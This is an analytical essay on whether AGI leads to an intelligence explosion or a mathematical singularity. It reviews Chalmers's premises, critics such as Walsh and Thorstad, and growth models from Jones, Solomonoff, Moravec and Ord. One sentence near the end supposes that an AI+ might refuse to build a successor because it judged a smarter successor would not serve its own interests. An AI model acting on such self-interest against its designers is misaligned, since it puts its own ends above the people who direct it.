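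Good's argument starts from a machine far above human level, and he connected it to AGI separately. He reckoned that if engineers could build a machine with the intellect of an ordinary person, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost. The time between the two would then depend mostly on how fast somebody could raise the money.

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow was too strong, because a machine that can design a better one may never do so, and the gains might shrink with each new machine. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good implicitly assumed machines could repeat the design step. The paper counts a process as recursive self-improvement even if the gains quickly die out.

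### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects its conclusion has to say which step fails. He distinguishes three levels of machine. His "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, which makes it an AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

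1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately defines the term narrowly, because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater.

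Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. He thinks "within years" would also be a reasonable reading of "soon after", and notes that some people would say "within days" for the step from AI+ to AI++. He chose the longer periods because they are conservative. Since "soon after" applies to both steps, the argument allows decades between AI and AI+ and decades more between AI+ and AI++, which could total more than Kurzweil's sixteen years.

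Citing Chalmers's argument to show that AGI and the singularity happen at the same time goes beyond what he claimed. His premises support the causal claim, if "soon" is read generously. Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, but his conclusion in line 4 is only that superintelligence will exist. If machines improved steadily from human level to superintelligence over sixty years, all four lines could be true without any explosion.

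Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, define an intelligence explosion or technological singularity as a chain of events in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. By this definition, AGI is the first event in a singularity only if the later events follow quickly. A separate argument is needed to show that they would.

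Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain seems to be a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half.

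The most relevant critics of the link between AGI and a singularity don't dispute that machines could reach human-level intelligence. The computer scientist Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicted superhuman AI in thirty or forty years and denied only that runaway growth would follow. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes what proponents expect to happen next.

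### Extendible methods

Chalmers supports the step from AI to AI+ with the idea of an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since beyond some point a more accurate emulation is no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, because engineers who have trained one system can get a better one by improving the learning algorithm or extending the training.

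Walsh singles out this claim about machine learning and asks why the improvement should come soon. He argues that progress in learning algorithms has been neither especially fast nor easy. Algorithms often reach a ceiling on a particular task that no amount of tuning seems to raise. He adds that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, succeeded largely because of bigger data sets and deeper networks, and that any improvement in the algorithms themselves took hard work.

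But using bigger data sets and deeper networks is a way of extending a method, so Walsh's example supports the premise he is attacking. The premise also doesn't require a machine to improve itself, because human engineers can extend the method, and it doesn't require a method that can be extended forever. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered a similar objection from the computer scientist Drew McDermott by pointing out that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough to get from AI to AI+.

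How far the method must be extended to produce an AI+ is less clear than Chalmers suggests. An AI may be only as intelligent as the average person, while an AI+ must be more intelligent than everyone. Chalmers says it follows from his definition that extending the method yields an AI+, but the definition guarantees only a more intelligent machine, which might be just slightly above average. To reach AI+, engineers have to keep extending the method through the whole upper half of the human range, so the premise needs a further claim about how wide that range is.

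### Is the human range narrow?

Good (1962) had already suggested that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He thought it would cost many times as much to build a machine with the intelligence of a baby as one with the intelligence of a lizard, but only a small percentage more to build one with the intelligence of Newton.

Comparing brains suggests that AI could pass through the human range quickly. Newton's brain had the same parts as anyone else's, arranged in much the same way, and it was not a hundred times the size. The difference between a dull person and a brilliant one looks enormous because we spend our lives comparing people, but on a scale that also includes lizards and mice, the two might be close together. If AI moves up such a scale at a steady pace, it will take a long time to reach the human range and very little time to cross it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this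 conclusion in 2002, in a passage that Walsh quotes, writing that the period in which machines and humans are roughly matched "will likely be brief".

Walsh calls it anthropocentric to assume that the runaway begins when machines pass human intelligence. Human intelligence lies on a wide spectrum that runs from the cockroach through the mouse to us, and he thinks Copernicus and Darwin should have taught us not to expect a special place on it. He also asks whether a machine would have to pass the average human or the smartest person ever before the runaway begins.

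Walsh is right that human level is not a special threshold. But that also means there is no particular reason for progress to pause there, and machines may pass the average person and then Newton as uneventfully as they passed the mouse. His objection counts against the idea that reaching human level triggers an explosion, but it supports the idea that machines won't stay at that level for long.

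Human level also matters for a reason that doesn't depend on the spectrum. People now design the machines, but once a machine can do that job better than they can, machines can take over the research. Taking over the research requires the skill of a good AI researcher, so an AGI with only median human ability might not start the process.

Walsh also objects that the argument is circular. People sometimes say that human intelligence is a tipping point because humans, alone among animals, can design new intelligence. This assumes that we are intelligent enough to design a machine that can start a singularity, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The objection holds against this short version, but Chalmers avoids it. He argues separately that we can build AI and that we can extend the method we used, and neither argument assumes that a singularity will follow.

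The narrow-range argument has a different weakness, which is that a range can be narrow on one scale and wide on another. Good compared costs, assuming that a machine's cost tracks the size and complexity of the brain it matches. Chess does not fit this assumption well. A chess program played in amateur tournaments in 1967, but none beat the reigning world champion in a match until 1997. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that helps explain why progress took so long. The computing power applied to chess and Go grew exponentially, while the programs' ratings rose only linearly. If each fixed gain in rating requires multiplying the computing power again, a program needs considerably more of it to match a champion than an amateur, however similar the two players' brains are.

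An AGI would have less far to go than those chess programs did. Genewein and colleagues expect that it would already be superhuman at many things, so only its weaker abilities would still have to cross the upper half of the human range. If AI research were one of its stronger abilities, it could help improve the weaker ones. Even if this took thirty years, as it did in chess, that would still be "within decades", so Premise 2 holds up well on Chalmers's reading of "soon after". The narrow-range argument alone can't justify reading "soon after" as weeks or months.

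### The proportionality thesis

For the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers makes Good's argument more precise. He uses δ for the difference in intelligence between human designers and the first machine to surpass them. Each later machine must be more intelligent than its own designer by at least δ. If δ is a ratio, such as 10%, and every machine produces such a successor, the series will eventually reach superintelligence. McDermott objected that ever smaller increases can approach a limit, but Chalmers's definition already excludes those. An opponent has to deny that every machine will be able to build a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ.

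This step assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that a more intelligent system is always better at designing intelligent systems, and better in the same proportion. Suppose the human designers have an intelligence of 100 on some suitable scale, and the best machine they can build has 110, making it 10% more intelligent than they are. By the thesis, the best machine it can build is at least 10% more intelligent than the best one the humans could build, so it has an intelligence of at least 121. The next machine has at least 133. The forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the human designers, and a hundredfold increase is Chalmers's example of what superintelligence might require.

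Now suppose returns diminish, so that the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before. The first three machines reach 110, 115.5 and 118.4, and no later machine reaches 122. Both series begin with the same machine at 110, so someone who had seen only that machine could not tell whether it would lead to superintelligence or to something slightly better than itself.

The proportionality thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take about four years if each took a month, and almost a century if each took two years. To conclude that superintelligence will follow soon rather than eventually, Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain. Even if the thesis is true, superintelligence could arrive long after AGI, because each generation might have to wait for something that faster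 thinking doesn't speed up.

The numbers also depend on intelligence having a meaningful scale. Both Chalmers and Walsh point out that exponential growth becomes linear if you measure intelligence logarithmically. Chalmers responds by restating the argument without intelligence. His version needs some capacity, plausibly programming ability, that improves the ability to create systems with more of the same capacity. It also needs the abilities people care about to rise along with that capacity. This version is easier to test, since one can measure programming ability, but it allows a lopsided explosion in which machines could become extremely good at writing programs without getting much better at curing diseases or making peace.

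Chalmers has little direct evidence for the proportionality thesis. He says that relatively small differences in people's design ability seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is Alan Turing, who designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so it doesn't show what would happen after many rounds of improvement. He adds that Chalmers has switched from intelligence to design ability, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer. The example also isn't clearly one of designers producing better designers, because it is doubtful whether Turing's machines could design anything.

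These criticisms are convincing, and Chalmers had not claimed to have proved the thesis. In his 2012 reply, he calls it the key issue and says that the success of his arguments may depend largely on it and on the structure of "intelligence space". He regrets that none of the commentators on his paper focused on the thesis.

In the same reply, Chalmers presents a parody of Good's argument, suggested to him by a teacher in the audience at a discussion in Berkeley. A superteacher would be better than any existing teacher at every teaching activity, including teaching teachers, so it could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually produce diminishing returns. A defender of Good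 can reasonably answer that AI designers can give each new "pupil" a better brain, but this removes only one cause of diminishing returns.

### Skill at a task and skill at improving

Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments against a singularity is that its advocates confuse intelligence at a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Deep learning systems became much better at recognizing speech without becoming any better at designing learning algorithms. He argues that people also learn a particular task far more easily than they learn to get better at learning. Average performance on IQ tests has risen slowly over the past century, but raising your own IQ is about as slow and painful as it was a hundred years ago.

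Walsh's distinction is sound, and advocates of recursive self-improvement make it too. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with defining recursive self-improvement as an increase in a system's capacity to improve, rather than in its performance on tasks. So steady improvement at chess or translation is not evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun.

Walsh's distinction weakens Chalmers's argument less, because that argument concerns machines that are more intelligent than any person. Walsh says people improved deep learning "by applying our own intelligence", and a machine with more of the same intelligence could presumably apply it to the same problem. The comparison with IQ also fails, because people cannot redesign their own brains or build better ones, while engineers routinely replace one AI model with a better one. Walsh's objection is stronger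 when applied to AGI, because a machine could match the average person at most tasks and still be useless at improving AI.

### Diminishing returns to research

Walsh also observes that AI systems tend to improve quickly at first and then run into difficulties, and that the problems may get harder faster than the machines get better. Thorstad develops this into his main argument against a singularity. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish are caught first and the ones that remain are deeper and shrewder.

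His clearest example is medicine. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, but by the 2000s the same amount led to less than one. Semiconductor research also became less productive, by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. The industry still doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years for decades by devoting far more people and money to the problem.

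Artificial researchers would not get tired or need decades of education. Thorstad accepts that they would also be better at handling large bodies of knowledge, and that human research slows down partly because people find this hard. But he thinks the productivity of artificial researchers would still decline, because most of the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, and any sensible researcher makes the easier discoveries first. Even a small decline would become very large over many generations of machines.

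He adds that improvements in computing don't translate directly into intelligence. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Bottlenecks could slow the process further. If engineers made nine-tenths of an algorithm's work instantaneous and could not speed up the rest, the algorithm would run only ten times as fast.

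The chip example also suggests the best reply to Thorstad. Chips kept improving while research productivity collapsed because the amount of research grew faster than its productivity fell. In a self-improvement loop, better AI means more and better researchers, so research effort could grow along with the difficulty. Yudkowsky accordingly treats Good's argument as a question about the returns on using intelligence to produce more intelligence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) accepts that each improvement in AI takes more research effort than the last, and derives the conditions under which improved AI would more than make up for this.

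Thorstad's evidence therefore shows that there is an obstacle to an explosion, but not that AI cannot overcome it. Fast progress in AI would not settle the matter either. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rapid growth in capability is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop is sustaining itself. Capability might be growing quickly because people are spending more money, for example.

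Thorstad is more successful against Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calculates AI's rate of progress by dividing the design effort going into it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. In the most explosive version of his model, he assumes that before AI contributes much to its own design, its capacity doubles every eighteen months under roughly constant effort. Recalcitrance would then fall as intelligence rose. He bases this assumption on past progress in hardware and software. But the effort behind that progress was not constant, as the semiconductor figures show, and doubling a computer's hardware does not double its intelligence. Thorstad's corrected history suggests that recalcitrance rises.

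Thorstad and Chalmers also address somewhat different claims. The hypothesis Thorstad attacks requires sustained, accelerating growth that makes machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calculates that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, and he considers such growth often too slow for an intelligence explosion. But twenty years is "within decades", so it would satisfy Chalmers's premise. A reader could therefore accept Thorstad's doubts about an explosion and still expect superintelligence within a generation of AI+. That reader would need a reason to think the doubling could continue for twenty years, and Thorstad's evidence about research productivity makes this harder to assume.

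### Limits to intelligence

Diminishing returns would be most severe if humans were already close to the highest possible intelligence. Walsh raises this possibility by comparing intelligence with other complex phenomena that have limits. For instance, the number of stable relationships a person can maintain seems to be between 100 and 250. He sees no reason to think we are near the limit of intelligence, but little reason to think the limit is far above us.

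*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) makes precise the idea that intelligence has a limit. It defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measures it from zero to one by averaging an agent's expected performance over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. AIXI, a theoretical agent that makes the best possible decisions but that no real computer could run, has the highest score.

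Hutter illustrates a ceiling on intelligence with a world where the only activity is tic-tac-toe. The perfect strategy is easy to find, and a player who has found it cannot become more intelligent in that world. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but computing it is infeasible, so players can approach it but not reach it. If the real world is more like chess, machines could keep improving, though each improvement might be small.

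Where the limit on intelligence lies matters more than whether it exists. If people are far below it, machines could become vastly more intelligent and still never reach it. Hutter doubts that we are near it but says he cannot rule it out. Chalmers thinks the space of possible computations is so vast that it would be extremely surprising if evolution's path through it had come close to the maximum. His argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how far above human intelligence the limit is.

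Walsh also appeals to computational complexity. Some problems get harder so quickly as they get larger that even exponential improvements in computing cannot keep up, and no computer can solve an undecidable problem. But these limits apply to people too. A superintelligence has to outperform human experts, which it can do without solving these problems.

### Copying and speeding up

The other main reason to expect a short interval is that digital minds are easy to copy. Each human AI researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Once one AGI has learned to do AI research, its owners can copy it like any other software, and every copy starts with the same knowledge. Owners with enough computing power could also run the copies faster than humans think. A thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do ten thousand years of human thinking in a year.

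Copying also weakens the objection that an AGI of median ability would know nothing about AI research. Even if training were expensive and failed many times, one success would be enough, because the trained copy could then be duplicated. However, if the median person could not become a good researcher even with unlimited time, neither could the AGI, and copying it would only produce more bad researchers.

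In 1985, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff discussed both a growing population of artificial researchers and their increasing speed. Chalmers combines the two in his 2012 reply. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He thinks such a being would be as far above us as we are above dogs, perhaps even mice. So even if no mind could be much more intelligent than ours, something close to a singularity might still happen. But five years contain about 158 million seconds, so a team of the same size would have to think about 158 million times as fast as people do.

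Hutter argues that extra speed and extra minds don't automatically amount to extra intelligence. He imagines a society of software minds inside a computer. If the computer speeds up the minds and their virtual world equally, they notice only that the world outside seems slower. If it speeds up only the minds, they have more time to think about each observation and should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. Walsh makes a simpler objection, adapted from Vinge, that a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess.

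Adding more minds does not make any of them more intelligent. Hutter allows that a large society might act like a single, more intelligent organism, as an ant colony does, but he finds it unclear how far this goes. He also sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more people take part in them.

Hutter's distinction is correct, but the copying argument can still hold. The copies need not be superintelligent, as long as they invent a superintelligence sooner than human researchers would, and Hutter says that larger societies can produce more inventions in a given time. The dog is a poor comparison because dogs can't do AI research at any speed, while human researchers already improve AI at ordinary speed. More researchers with human abilities, working faster, should make more progress in a year unless something other than thinking limits them.

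Limited computing power might hold back artificial researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the sceptical view that researchers eventually have to test their ideas in experiments that use a great deal of computing power. A million artificial researchers sharing one data centre could spend most of their time waiting for results, and running the researchers would use some of the computing power their experiments need. Hutter finds an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power implausible, even if the algorithms improve. The ability to copy artificial researchers is a good reason to expect research to speed up after AGI, but the size of the speed-up can't be estimated without an estimate of this bottleneck.

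### Which premises survive

These objections do not refute Chalmers's first two premises. The critics discussed here mostly grant that human-level AI is possible, and none shows that people would be unable to improve on it within decades. Walsh expects machines to become more intelligent than people, although he thinks we may have to program much of this painfully ourselves. He disagrees with Chalmers about the step from AI+ to AI++.

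That step remains unproven. Chalmers can restrict the proportionality thesis to one type of machine and to as many generations as superintelligence requires, but that may still be dozens of generations, and the example of Turing provides almost no evidence about the later ones. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that the thesis will hold for that long, though he doesn't prove that it will fail. The copying argument makes a large acceleration after AGI likely enough to take seriously, but it doesn't make it certain that the acceleration will continue to superintelligence.

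Even if all three premises are true, people or machines could choose to stop building more intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to a singularity is a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision not to continue. Hutter agrees, although he does not consider it very likely. Governments might forbid research on AI+ after seeing what AGI does. An AI+ might refuse to build a successor because its designers made it that way, or because it realized that a more intelligent successor would not serve its interests. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government might prevent such research, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create AI+ first.

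## Whether self-improvement leads to a mathematical singularity

Chalmers's argument ends with superintelligence, which is still a finite amount of intelligence. A mathematical singularity requires singular growth, in which capability passes every finite level before a fixed date. For example, the formula 1/(1 − t) equals 1 at time 0, 2 at time ½ and 1,000 at time 0.999, and is undefined at time 1.

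Whether a model of self-improvement has a singularity depends on how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. The usual model is a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the capability of AI on some scale, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and the constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much faster progress becomes as capability grows. If capability doubles, progress becomes 41% faster when r is ½, twice as fast when r is 1, and four times as fast when r is 2.

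| r | Type of growth | Each doubling, compared with the last | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | Quadratic | 41% longer | No |
| 0.9 | Slower than exponential | 7% longer | No |
| 1 | Exponential | The same length | No |
| 1.1 | Hyperbolic | 7% shorter | Yes, after about 15 times the first doubling time |
| 2 | Hyperbolic | Half as long | Yes, after twice the first doubling time |

When r is below 1, each doubling of capability takes longer than the last, though capability still eventually passes every level. When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit within a finite time.

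Any exponent above 1 makes the equation produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) was surprised that raising the exponent from 1 to 2 was enough to produce one. He then tried exponents closer to 1, written as (n + 1)/n, and found that the singularity occurred at time n. An exponent of 1.01 therefore puts it at time 100, and 1.001 at time 1,000.

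### When AI supplies the research labour

Economists have mostly avoided equations like these. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) quotes two papers whose equations for the growth of knowledge exclude explosive growth, one of them on the ground that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. Sandberg thinks this is a poor reason to reject a model, since a model can describe the present and near future well even if something it leaves out becomes dominant before the singularity.

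Several recent models of self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995, which makes explosive growth harder to get:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, so twice as many of them produce less than twice as much. The exponent β is above 0 because later ideas are harder to find, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. The exponent on A, 1 − β, is therefore below 1, so with a constant number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed its actual exponential growth to the growing population.

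AI changes this by making the number of researchers depend on the technology. Suppose AI systems do research as well as people, and let A measure how much research labour one unit of computing power can supply. With C units of computing power, the amount of labour is L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the supply of computing power stays roughly constant, this has the same form as the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. It has a singularity whenever λ is greater than β, which means the extra researchers that better algorithms make possible must more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

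If λ is 0.6, for example, twice as many researchers get about one and a half times as much done. With β at 0.4, r is then 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and the model diverges after about eight times the first doubling time. With β at 0.8, r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer, and there is no singularity. The equation does not determine which value of β is correct.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford points out that this model describes growing labour, since A measures efficiency. The researchers become more numerous or faster, but not more intelligent. He suggests treating it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But the supply of competent researchers could reach a singularity without intelligence doing so.

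### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ten years before Jones published his equation, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) used the same feedback to model a research community of people and machines. The community grows with the money spent on AI and with the computing power each dollar buys. In 1985 computing power per dollar was doubling roughly every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that it improved at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, computing power per dollar would double every two years.

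In his combined equation, the growth rate of the community depends on the square of its size, so the community becomes infinite at a finite date, which depends on annual spending. If a year's spending would buy, at initial prices, enough machines to equal the whole human community, he calculated that this would happen after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth 21.51, so a hundredfold cut in the budget delays the date by only about seventeen years. Solving his equation exactly gives about a tenth of a year less in each case.

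In Ord's simpler version of the idea, AI takes over the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. These times add up to four years, at which point computing speed in the model becomes infinite.

Even in this model, AGI and the singularity have different dates, because AI has to be able to do the research at the start of the four years and the singularity comes at the end. Solomonoff himself expected a longer gap. He expected a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in its own fields, which may be somewhat less than an AGI. Building ten thousand copies, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would then take about ten more years, and the singularity would come after that.

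Solomonoff did not expect anything to become infinite, and wrote that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Past price declines had required one radically new technology after another, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He called infinity "a bit high" but thought it very likely that the research community would become at least a hundred times as large within eleven years.

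He was more optimistic than the economists about the gains from adding capacity. In an afterthought to the paper, he argued that multiplying a machine's capacity by some factor would increase its scientific output by much more than that factor. Human scientists can share ideas only through speech and writing, while the parts of a single machine would have rapid access to everything in the others. In Jones's terms, λ could then be greater than 1, which would make a singularity much easier to reach. The 1995 equation describes human researchers, so it isn't obvious that copies of one program would duplicate each other's work to the same extent. They might do so more, since identical researchers are likely to have the same ideas.

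A small change to the simple model removes the singularity. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because manufacturing chips or running experiments still takes time. The first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, so computing speed is 16 times higher after 3.75 years. From then on it doubles every three months. After four years, when computing speed in the simple model becomes infinite, it has risen only 32-fold here. After ten years it has risen more than 500 million-fold, but because the growth is exponential, it remains finite at every date.

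### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord shows that this is specific to using a power of A. If the rate of progress is A log A, growth is faster than any exponential, but capability never becomes infinite. In the simplest version, capability that starts at 10 reaches 523 after one unit of time, about 24 million after two, and more than 10²⁰ after three.

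The difference again comes from the total time. Under this equation, the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n as long as the first. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ... eventually passes any number, although it takes 12,367 terms to pass 10. So infinitely many doublings take infinitely long, even though each is shorter than the last. A model based on any other equation of this kind has a singularity if the total time for all the small gains, up to infinity, is finite.

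Moravec had found the same boundary in 2003. A rate of x(1 + log x) gave him "vastly fast double exponential, but without a singularity", while squaring the logarithm produced a singularity. His earlier paper, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), assumes that every addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. Computing then improves exponentially if people do the research at a steady pace, but reaches a singularity if computers do it. Moravec called the assumption "surely too optimistic", since new ideas often make old ones obsolete, but he still got a singularity when he assumed that computing power grew only as the square of knowledge.

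Kurzweil preferred the A log A form. In a 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, he argued that the value of a network to each user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. The internet would not become twice as useful to him if twice as many people used it. Multiplying by the number of users gives a total value of n log n. He also rejected singular growth because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. He repeated this objection in the mathematical appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, where he said the trends so far matched a double exponential.

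Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, did not believe in one in the mathematical sense. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, he explained that the metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity. Writers often miss this. Genewein and colleagues, for instance, write that the possibility of hyperbolic growth led Kurzweil to devote two books to the singularity, although the growth he had in mind was not hyperbolic.

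However, his argument from a finite world is weaker than it looks, because a finite world also rules out unlimited double exponential growth. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil puts the capacity of the universe at about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second. The double exponential that starts at 10 would pass that number after four and a half units of time. Both models have to fail at some point, so the finiteness of the world gives no reason to prefer one to the other before they fail.

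Sandberg also points out that an earlier version of Kurzweil's model, from 2001, produced the double exponential by assuming that the resources devoted to computing grow exponentially, independently of knowledge. If growing knowledge also increased those resources, for example by making the economy richer, the model would have a singularity. This feedback is hard for Kurzweil to deny, because his law of accelerating returns says that a more effective technology attracts more resources.

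### Why the generation time matters

In the equations so far, AI gets better at research continuously and uses each improvement immediately. Real self-improvement happens in rounds, because people or AI systems have to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are thirty metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps, about one every tenth of a second.

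The steps are too short to matter in audio, but in AI they may take months or years. If capability A starts at 1 and follows the equation dA/dt = A², with time measured in years, it becomes infinite after exactly one year in the continuous model. If the improvement instead arrives only at the end of each year, capability goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over the first five years. It stays finite in every later year too, even with larger gains per round, because a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

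Singular growth is impossible if rounds of self-improvement have a fixed length, or if they get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. A singularity requires infinitely many rounds before a fixed date, so the length of the rounds has to approach zero.

The generation time also has to approach zero quickly enough. Ord's central result, which he calls the Singularity Theorem, is that growth in rounds is singular if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and capability rises without limit as the rounds continue. He calls the first condition the Zeno condition, because it lets infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. The proof is short. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and if capability has a limit, even infinitely many rounds cannot take it past that limit. When both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds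 happen by the end of the total time and carry capability past every level.

The two conditions are independent, so exceeding one by a wide margin cannot make up for narrowly missing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n months and multiplies capability C by 2^C, capability grows extremely fast, but the times add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. If the nth round instead takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 months, and adds only 1/n to capability, the gains keep shrinking, but capability still grows without bound. The times add up to about eight years and five months, so there is a singularity at that point.

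The theorem also explains why the simple version of Solomonoff's model produces a singularity. The generation time halves every round, which is more than fast enough. Moravec found that the speed of computers doesn't have to grow exponentially. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, all the rounds together take only about 1.6 times as long as the first, but if it is only n times as fast, the total time is infinite.

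Ord concludes that singular growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that we should expect growth to be faster than exponential but not singular by default. Given that improvement comes in rounds, the mathematics supports him as long as something keeps generation times above zero, but his argument for that is informal. The feedback loops he considers take anywhere from decades (developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process) to months (finding better ways to train a model) to seconds (changing the software around the model). The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same.

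This is a convincing reason to expect some minimum. But Ord does not estimate how low the minimum is, and its size matters far more to anybody living through the transition than whether it is exactly zero.

### How real growth would end

Ord acknowledges that his categories depend on what happens as time or capability goes to infinity, and that no real process gets that far. He doubts that anyone working on these models expects capability to become infinite. They believe a singular model may fit part of the path better than an exponential one. Sandberg compares these models to theories of gravity, which also contain singularities. Physicists take those singularities as signs of where the theory stops applying, and continue to use it everywhere else.

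Several researchers found that historical world population growth fitted a hyperbola well, with the number of people becoming infinite at a fixed date. Sandberg reports that the fit has failed since 1970, and a forecast for 2025 based on the hyperbola would have been badly wrong. The economist Robin Hanson got a better fit to two million years of world output with three successive exponential phases, for hunting, farming and industry, in which output doubled every 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years respectively. In his model, each acceleration ended in steady growth at a much higher rate.

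Ord expects an intelligence explosion to look similar. At first capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the time needed to produce each new generation falls, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth settles into a much quicker exponential, provided each generation still multiplies capability by about the same factor. If each generation only added a fixed amount, growth would become linear instead. Finally capability levels off near some ceiling. Genewein and colleagues also expect an S-shaped curve, and say that nobody knows where it will begin to flatten.

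An intelligence explosion could end below the highest possible level of intelligence. According to Ord, it might stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, or earlier because of flaws in the system that started it. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, so an explosion could end well short of an all-knowing machine. Two explosions could also end at different levels.

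People living through such a process would find it very hard to tell which kind of growth was under way. Suppose capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Someone who knew only the equation dA/dt = kA^r would conclude that a singularity was coming. But if growth rates kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would never become infinite. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can provide some evidence but can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because slow growth can speed up later and fast growth can slow down. Measurements of AI are also rough, and the models are extremely sensitive to small differences near the boundary between growth that leads to a singularity and growth that doesn't. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

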